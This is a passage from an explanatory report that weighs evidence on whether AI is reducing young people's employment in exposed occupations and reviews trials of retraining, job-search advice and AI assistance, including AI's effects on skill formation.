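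Workers in all four Nordic countries can use much the same AI tools. If AI alone were reducing young people's employment, one would expect the results to be more similar. National conditions, such as how much hiring rose during the pandemic, and the different end dates may both explain some of the disagreement.

### American surveys

The Budget Lab at Yale University published an analysis on 14 October 2026 that found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes an earlier Budget Lab report, which found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

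The mix of occupations is too coarse to detect the gap found in the Stanford data. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample, and just over half of them worked in exposed occupations. An 11 per cent fall in employment among these young exposed workers reduces total employment by at most 0.6 per cent, and hiring of older workers in the same occupations could offset even that.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the main US household survey to study young people's unemployment in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment made the rate nearly 2 percentage points higher, but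 this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment. It doesn't rule out a shift between occupations, because a graduate who hoped to become an analyst but works in a café still counts as employed. In the Stanford data, employment grew in less exposed jobs while it fell in exposed ones, which is consistent with such a shift.

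### Exposed jobs before ChatGPT

If AI caused the problems in exposed occupations, they should have started after employers gained access to the technology. Frank and colleagues tested this with US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For each occupation, state and month, they divided the number of benefit claimants who last worked in that occupation by the number of people employed in it. This approximates a worker's risk of being on benefits.

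That risk is normally 20 to 80 per cent lower in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The gap widened in 2020 and 2021, when people in exposed jobs could more often work from home. It began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster. Overall, it has been similar to its pre-pandemic level.

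This is strong evidence against mass layoffs caused by the first chatbots, but weaker evidence about entry-level hiring. People who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so graduates who cannot find a first job are mostly missing from these records. The study also covers only 22 broad occupational groups. Its main finding is therefore compatible with the Stanford study, which also shows no widespread job loss and attributes the young workers' gap to hiring.

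Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study graduates. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to start the jobs most exposed to AI at the same point after graduation, and this too began before ChatGPT. These graduates were also under-represented in better-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broader problem than AI.

The profiles cover fewer months for recent graduates, which made 2023 and 2024 graduates who entered exposed jobs appear to have searched for longer than their classmates, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Among first jobs that started within 12 months, the class of 2023 still found exposed jobs faster than other jobs.

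### Over-hiring, interest rates, remote work and education

Frank and colleagues point to several influences that were already present in early 2022. One is that hiring fell back after the pandemic boom, especially in technology, where advertisements for software developers peaked early that year. A US tax change also made firms spread the deduction of software developers' salaries over five years, which raised the immediate cost of employing them. But the gap in the Stanford data hardly changes when computer occupations are excluded, and is only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded, so neither influence can explain most of it.

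To test whether over-hiring was more widespread, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a set of firms back to January 2018 and compared young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth from 2018–19 to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022 it had returned to about its pre-pandemic relative level, and the remaining 17 points or so of the fall came later. If firms were only correcting their over-hiring, the fall should have stopped in late 2022.

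A possible objection to that argument is that employers might still have had more junior staff than they needed in 2024, even though people hired at 23 in 2021 were by then 26 and no longer counted as young workers. If so, employment in exposed occupations should have grown unusually fast at ages 26 to 30 after 2022. It grew about 5 points more slowly than in the least exposed occupations, although that difference could be chance. Over-hiring is therefore a good explanation for the decline up to late 2022 but a poor one for what followed.

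The Stanford researchers tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table shows how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Taking account of | Gap at ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% range |
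|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work offered in job advertisements | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. The occupations most sensitive to them are in areas such as construction, which have little exposure to AI. However, the sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

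Frank and colleagues reach a different conclusion about interest rates. In their unemployment data, exposed occupations lost more of their advantage when the US central bank's rate was higher. ChatGPT appears to have a large effect if they leave interest rates out, but the period after its release adds almost nothing to the explanation once they include them. Rates and AI use both rose after 2022, however, so their effects cannot be cleanly separated using a single national interest rate.

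Higher interest rates probably explain much of the early fall in hiring, but they are a weak explanation for the still-growing gap among young workers. In the US, that gap kept widening until mid-2026, even though rates had stabilised and then fallen. In Sweden, job advertisements fell after the rate rise, but young people's employment declined mainly in 2024 and 2025.

The role of remote work remains more disputed. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for it greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. But they classified workers by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and classified jobs by seniority. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 was related to the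 availability of remote work in their occupation.

Differences in education are the most serious challenge to the view that AI caused the gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap and leaves a range that just includes zero. This could be because the pandemic disrupted students' education, or because demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also be because AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. These explanations are hard to distinguish with the data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates.

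One result suggests that disrupted education does not fully explain the fall in young workers' employment. Among occupations with few graduates, their employment still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. Frank and colleagues also provide modest evidence that AI has not made courses in the skills it can assist with worthless. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that language models can assist with found jobs slightly faster than before, relative to other graduates. However, students choose their own courses, and the most recent course outlines in the data are from 2017.

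### How well the payroll sample represents the country

The 19 per cent figure may not apply to the United States as a whole. ADP's sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees and too many workers in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points among young workers in the payroll data, but 2.2 points in the government's American Community Survey, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

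The two sources give similar results for office-based industries (professional services, information and finance), where the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. But in education, health and public administration, exposed jobs did 7.4 points worse than others in the payroll data and 24.5 points better in the survey. Part of this discrepancy may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey to allow for immigration. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside the ADP sample, such as hospitals or new firms.

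The decline therefore seems real in the industries where many people would expect to see AI's effects first, but its national size is uncertain. Multiplying 19 per cent by the number of young Americans in exposed occupations would probably overstate the number of missing jobs.

### Comparing occupations and comparing firms

Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even if the employer also provided training and its own chatbot. This seems to contradict the idea that AI caused the gap, but whether it does depends on how AI affects firms that don't adopt it.

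The hypothetical cases below show why. Half of all firms adopt AI, and junior employment in less exposed occupations does not change.

| What reduces junior employment | Exposed jobs at adopting firms | Exposed jobs at other firms | Result from comparing occupations | Result from comparing firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, at all firms | −10% | −10% | −10% | No difference |
| AI, only at firms that adopt it | −20% | 0% | −10% | 20 points worse at adopters |
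| AI, at adopters and their competitors | −10% | −10% | −10% | No difference |

In the third case, firms that have not adopted AI might lose customers to those that have, or leave junior posts empty because they expect AI to do the work soon. Comparisons between occupations would show the same result in all three cases, so they cannot identify the cause. Comparisons between firms can distinguish the second case from the other two, but not the first from the third. The Danish results are good evidence against the second case up to the end of 2024.

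Firms that adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that hide its effects. If adopters were already about to expand, their growth could offset a fall in junior hiring caused by AI. This seems to be a limited problem in Denmark, because employment followed similar paths at adopting and non-adopting workplaces before ChatGPT, and firms' observable characteristics explain only 1.3 per cent of the variation in encouragement to use AI within an occupation.

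Defining an adopter is harder, because many workers use chatbots without their employer's encouragement. Among Danish workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41 per cent had used them at work, compared with 93 per cent where the employer encouraged use, provided a chatbot and offered training. Comparing these workplaces measures the effect of greater use rather than the effect of using AI at all. If chatbots reduced junior hiring in proportion to the share of staff who used them, the comparison would capture only about half of the effect.

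In an American study that defined adoption differently, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger counted firms as adopters if they advertised jobs dedicated to generative AI. They found that junior employment fell at those firms relative to others from 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements capture ordinary chatbot use. The difference in definitions may explain the different results, since a firm that hires specialists to build AI into its operations has probably gone further than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. Frank and colleagues add that junior employment in the American data began to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released.

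Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US states by how much people there used Claude, because ADP's records do not identify employers and so could not show which firms had adopted AI. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in those with the lightest. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing junior hiring, but heavy use may be more common where there are many technology firms and remote jobs, in which case the same rival explanations would remain possible.

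## Trials of retraining, job-search advice and AI assistance

Hiring and payroll records can suggest which workers are falling behind, but not what would help them. Comparing people who took a course with people who didn't is unreliable, because those who enrol may be more motivated or already have better prospects. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning help by lottery, so the two groups are alike on average at the start. Researchers have run such trials of training for low-paid people, advice for job seekers and AI tools. But much of the evidence on retraining after a layoff comes from weaker comparisons.

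### Training for one industry

Sectoral training programmes prepare people for particular jobs in an industry that is hiring, such as IT or health care. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four US evaluations in which 6,465 eligible applicants entered a lottery for places. The applicants generally had low incomes, and most had no job. More than three-quarters were Black or Hispanic, and nearly all had finished high school but not college.

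Per Scholas, a New York provider, taught IT skills for 15 weeks. Year Up gave people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and then a six-month internship, often at a large company. Project Quest, in San Antonio, supported people through one to three years of health-care courses at community colleges. The programmes also taught general work habits and helped people find jobs.

| Evaluation | Target jobs | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain |
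|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers, including Per Scholas) | IT, health care, transport, manufacturing, environmental clean-up | 14% | 12% (year 6) |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers, including Per Scholas) | Computer repair, health care, construction, manufacturing | 29% | – |
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | 39% | 34% (year 5) |
| Project Quest | Health care | Slight loss, as most were still studying | 15% (year 11) |

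These figures compare everyone who won a place, including those who dropped out, with everyone who didn't. The gains came more from better-paid jobs than from extra work. In years 2 and 3, WorkAdvance raised earnings by 13 per cent but the number of quarters with any earnings by only 5 per cent.

The gains in earnings depended heavily on the jobs people trained for. Per Scholas graduates who went into IT most often became computer support specialists or network administrators, occupations that paid about $49,000 and $63,000 a year on average. The programme raised earnings by 31 per cent. St. Nick's Alliance, another WorkAdvance provider, trained people for pest control and hazardous material removal, which paid about $27,000 and $33,000. Its training had almost no effect on earnings.

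Later trials had mixed results. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28 per cent in the second year, but three health-care programmes had no detectable effect within three years. Applicants who lost the lottery for places on those three could study elsewhere, and the winners received little more training than they did. The three programmes also seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did. Training people for a growing industry is therefore not enough if the jobs pay badly or similar courses are already available.

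### What screening changes

Providers in these trials screened applicants before the lottery. Depending on the provider, WorkAdvance applicants had to pass a drug test, read and do maths at a 6th- to 10th-grade level, or hold a high-school qualification. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably put off less motivated applicants.

Screening cannot explain the difference in earnings, because the people who lost the lottery had passed the same tests. But it limits who the results apply to. If 40 out of 100 applicants pass and training raises their earnings by a fifth, its effect on the other 60 remains unknown. Admitting everyone might also reduce the gains for people who would have passed, since employers may trust a provider's recommendation partly because the provider screens applicants. Katz and colleagues suggest that people who fail the screening could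 first join a youth programme or take a subsidised job.

A displaced office clerk might pass the screening easily but have much more pay to recover. WorkAdvance applicants who lost the lottery earned about $14,600 a year, so the 13 per cent gain was worth about $2,000. For a clerk whose pay has fallen from $40,000 to $30,000, an extra $2,000 would make up a fifth of the loss.

### Retraining after a layoff

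Trade Adjustment Assistance is a US programme that offers retraining and longer unemployment benefits to people who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. Government investigators decide which groups of workers qualify, and some approve more cases than others. Because cases reach investigators almost at random, Hyman used investigators' leniency as an instrumental variable in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022). The results apply only to borderline cases, since all investigators would approve the strongest cases and reject the weakest.

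Hyman followed 300,000 workers and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, through both higher pay and more time in work, but the annual gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. In the most disrupted regions, approved workers were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better opportunities. Hyman attributes the lasting part of the gain to training rather than the benefit payments.

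Earlier studies were less favourable. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted Congress to end the programme, cites four evaluations that found it ineffective, most recently in 2012. Those evaluations were not randomised either, and Hyman's use of near-random variation probably guards better against comparing people with different prospects. The length of the follow-up also matters, because people in full-time training earn little at first. Researchers who followed Project Quest participants for only two years would have concluded that the programme failed.

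Even effective training may be too small in scale to make up for the earnings workers lose after being displaced. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues that most of this loss comes from lower pay in the next job, and that ordinary US training programmes had too little money to offset much of it.

### Training people who leave AI-exposed jobs

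*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied the main federal training programme, which serves people who are poor or have lost their jobs. The researchers matched trainees from 108,215 periods of training that ended between 2012 and 2023 with people who received only job-search help. Both people in each pair left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on characteristics such as age, sex, education and location.

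Trainees from the more exposed half of occupations, which includes cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives, earned about $1,470 (about 14 per cent) more a quarter than their matches over the following nine months. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained roughly a third more.

Caseworkers decided who could train, and they may have favoured people likely to succeed. This is less of a concern because the two groups had similar earnings beforehand, even though the researchers did not match them on earnings. But the groups may still have differed in motivation, and nine months is too short to show whether the gain fades.

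People who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter. Hyman and colleagues' abstract describes this as 29 per cent less than exposed workers gained from more general training. But the comparison figure of $1,470 is the average for all trainees from exposed occupations, including those who trained for another exposed job. If half of them trained for exposed jobs and gained $1,040, the others must have gained about $1,900, which would make the penalty 45 per cent. The cause is also unclear, because exposed jobs such as office clerk may pay less than other jobs open to trainees. The exposure score dates from 2018 and most of the training took place before ChatGPT, so the penalty is weak evidence about courses in using generative AI.

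Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that trainees from them move to work that is both better paid and more exposed to AI than their matches' work. Chance alone could produce much of this share, which they call large. If two separate coin tosses decided whether a trainee did better than their match on pay and on exposure, a quarter of trainees would do better on both. On the main exposure measure, 26 to 28 per cent of individual trainees did so.

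Most of the gain from training came in recent years, when employers were short of staff. In a revised abstract with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because they moved into less exposed work. If AI reduced hiring in many occupations at once, the same courses might achieve much less.

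*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, seems to contradict this. It covers over 23 million records from the same programme and finds that participants rarely moved into less routine work and many returned to their old field. However, Hyman and colleagues counted only about 1.7 million training periods from 2012 to 2023, so most of the 23 million records must belong to people who received other help, such as job-search advice. The two studies also measure exposure differently. DeepMind's paper warns that pay may recover after a layoff even without help, so a study needs a comparison group, as Hyman and colleagues had.

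### Suggesting other occupations

Advice is much cheaper than training. In *Providing advice to jobseekers at low cost* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2019), job seekers searched for real vacancies in a computer room once a week for twelve weeks. Half used their own search terms, while the other half saw suggestions of related occupations based on labour market data. The suggestions broadened searches and led to more interviews, especially for those who had been searching narrowly.

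The same researchers then built automatic suggestions into an online job-search platform for long-term unemployed people in Britain. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026), they report large positive effects on finding a stable job and on reaching a set level of total earnings. The effects were larger for people who had been out of work longer. People who received suggestions also found more jobs in the suggested occupations, which makes it more likely that the advice caused the effects.

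General information seems to help less. The World Economic Forum (2016) describes a trial by Altmann and colleagues in which a brochure about the labour market had no effect overall but some effect among people at risk of long-term unemployment.

In *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, Belot, de Koning and colleagues report a larger trial that included every registered job seeker in selected occupations with few vacancies per job seeker. Two-thirds were emailed suggestions of alternative occupations with better prospects. Most recipients opened the email, but few of those also sent a motivational video watched it. Among unemployed people in occupations with persistently poor prospects, employment, hours and income all rose by about 4 per cent, a small gain per person but a large one relative to the cost of an email.

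### Whether advised workers displace others

A trial can show a benefit even if job-search advice creates no extra employment. Suppose that 900 people compete for 450 jobs and 600 of them receive advice. If 304 of the advised and 146 of the others find work, the advised are 4 per cent more likely to succeed. But 450 people would have found work even if nobody had received advice.

Suggesting occupations with more vacancies should reduce displacement, because some of those vacancies might otherwise have stayed open. If advised clerks do displace anyone, it may be people already looking for work in the suggested occupations. Comparing advised and unadvised clerks would miss those losses. It would also miss some of the benefit, since the unadvised clerks would face less competition for clerical jobs.

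To measure how far people who get help displace other job seekers, researchers need to vary the share of people helped from place to place. Katz and colleagues describe a French trial of job-search assistance by Crépon and colleagues that did this by randomising at two levels. Young people who got help displaced many others where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Job-search help may therefore do least for total employment in a slump, when the most people need it. Training has an advantage over job-search help if it gives people skills that employers cannot otherwise find.

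### Older workers and people with few savings

Long courses suit people who have decades of work ahead of them. Project Quest cost about $10,500 per person, not counting the colleges' own costs, and Katz and colleagues estimate that participants' extra earnings had probably exceeded this by the ninth year, when someone who started at 58 would be 67. Shorter courses can pay off sooner. Per Scholas cost about $4,500 more per person than the services other applicants used, and raised earnings by $28,700 over five years. But a 58-year-old network administrator with no experience may find it harder to get hired than a 28-year-old, and these trials do not show whether employers would treat them alike.

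Savings matter because trainees give up pay while they study. WorkAdvance participants earned less than the comparison group for the first six months, and Project Quest participants for two years. Before 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid people in full-time training for up to two years. Hyman found that training rather than these payments produced the lasting gain, but many people could not have afforded to train without the payments.

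For older workers, topping up pay may be better than retraining. Since 2002, Trade Adjustment Assistance has also offered wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone aged 50 or over takes a lower-paid job. Advice about other occupations is useful even to people without savings, because they can follow it without giving up income. But it is of little help if every similar occupation requires a qualification they lack.

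### Performance with AI

AI tools might make some retraining unnecessary by letting inexperienced people do skilled work. The best-known early evidence is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,172 customer-support agents. Their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). Novice and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34 per cent, while the most experienced hardly improved.

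This was not a randomised trial, so teams that got the assistant early may have differed from the rest. Still, randomised trials with professional writers, consultants and programmers also found larger gains for weaker or less experienced workers. In a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, by contrast, AI advice had no clear effect on average, but stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost. Customer-support agents answer many similar questions, whereas entrepreneurs have to judge which suggestions suit their business.

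Most of these studies compare people in the same occupation, who tend to have similar education. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 with different levels of education. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several documents and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

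Without AI, less educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations below the more educated. Both groups improved with AI, and the gap shrank by three-quarters to 0.14. This suggests that AI could help people without degrees do some office tasks well. The result doesn't show that employers would hire them for those tasks, or pay them more if everyone else had the same tool.

### Skill without AI

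Workers also need skills they can use when the AI tool is unavailable or wrong, and they usually build those skills by practising. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI interferes with this learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

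According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. The largest gap was in finding errors, a skill people need to check AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. The size of the quiz gap is also uncertain because the trial had only 52 people, and the reported effect size implies a range of about 4 to 30 points.

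*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials in which people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. In the first trial, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent for the control group.

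Much of that gap probably came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but the AI group could pass by copying answers. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In a second trial, they tested everyone's ability before providing AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71 against 77 per cent). That estimate is more reliable, but nobody earned more for correct answers, so participants had less reason to persist than they would have at work.

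Using AI does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

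| Trial | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated adults | Scores up 1.24 standard deviations | Up 0.17 standard deviations |
| Cruces and colleagues, more educated adults | Up 0.83 standard deviations | No clear change |
| Shen and Tamkin, programmers | No clear gain in speed | Down 17 points |
| Liu and colleagues, second trial | More problems solved | Down 6 points |
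| Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates | Essays rated 0.34 standard deviations higher | Up 7.2 points, then 3.9 a week later |

How people used AI may explain much of the disagreement. The undergraduates most often asked it to explain concepts, and spent less time writing and more time reading. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, four who handed all the work to AI averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent.

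People chose how to use the tool, so these comparisons may partly reflect ability or motivation. To rule this out, a trial would have to assign some people to ask for hints and others to ask for answers. But the groups in Liu and colleagues' study had similar scores before they used AI, which makes ability a less likely explanation.

Participants in these trials used AI for an hour at most, while people learn an occupation over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, using the records of 10,419 people who practised competitive programming online between 2018 and 2025. Skill grew more slowly among people whose practice showed stronger signs of AI doing the work. This pattern did not appear among users who had reached elite competitions. The study was not randomised, and people who were losing interest might both rely on AI and improve more slowly. *Toward Measuring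 AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that AI companies' usage records cover far more people but do not show whether they are learning.

The results of Cruces and colleagues are encouraging for low-paid workers, since the less educated kept a small part of their improvement without AI. But the follow-up came immediately after the task and covered the same business problem, so it does not show that people could solve a different one. A worker who relies on AI to do a better job may also be in a weak position if the employer later decides the tool can do the job alone.

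None of these experiments focused on older workers. The closest evidence is a trial with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite. Using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior lawyers later did without it, but did not do the same for junior lawyers. Senior lawyers may learn more because they can tell which parts of a draft are good. An older clerk who stays in the same field might benefit in the same way, but one who retrains for a new occupation would be inexperienced, like the junior lawyers.
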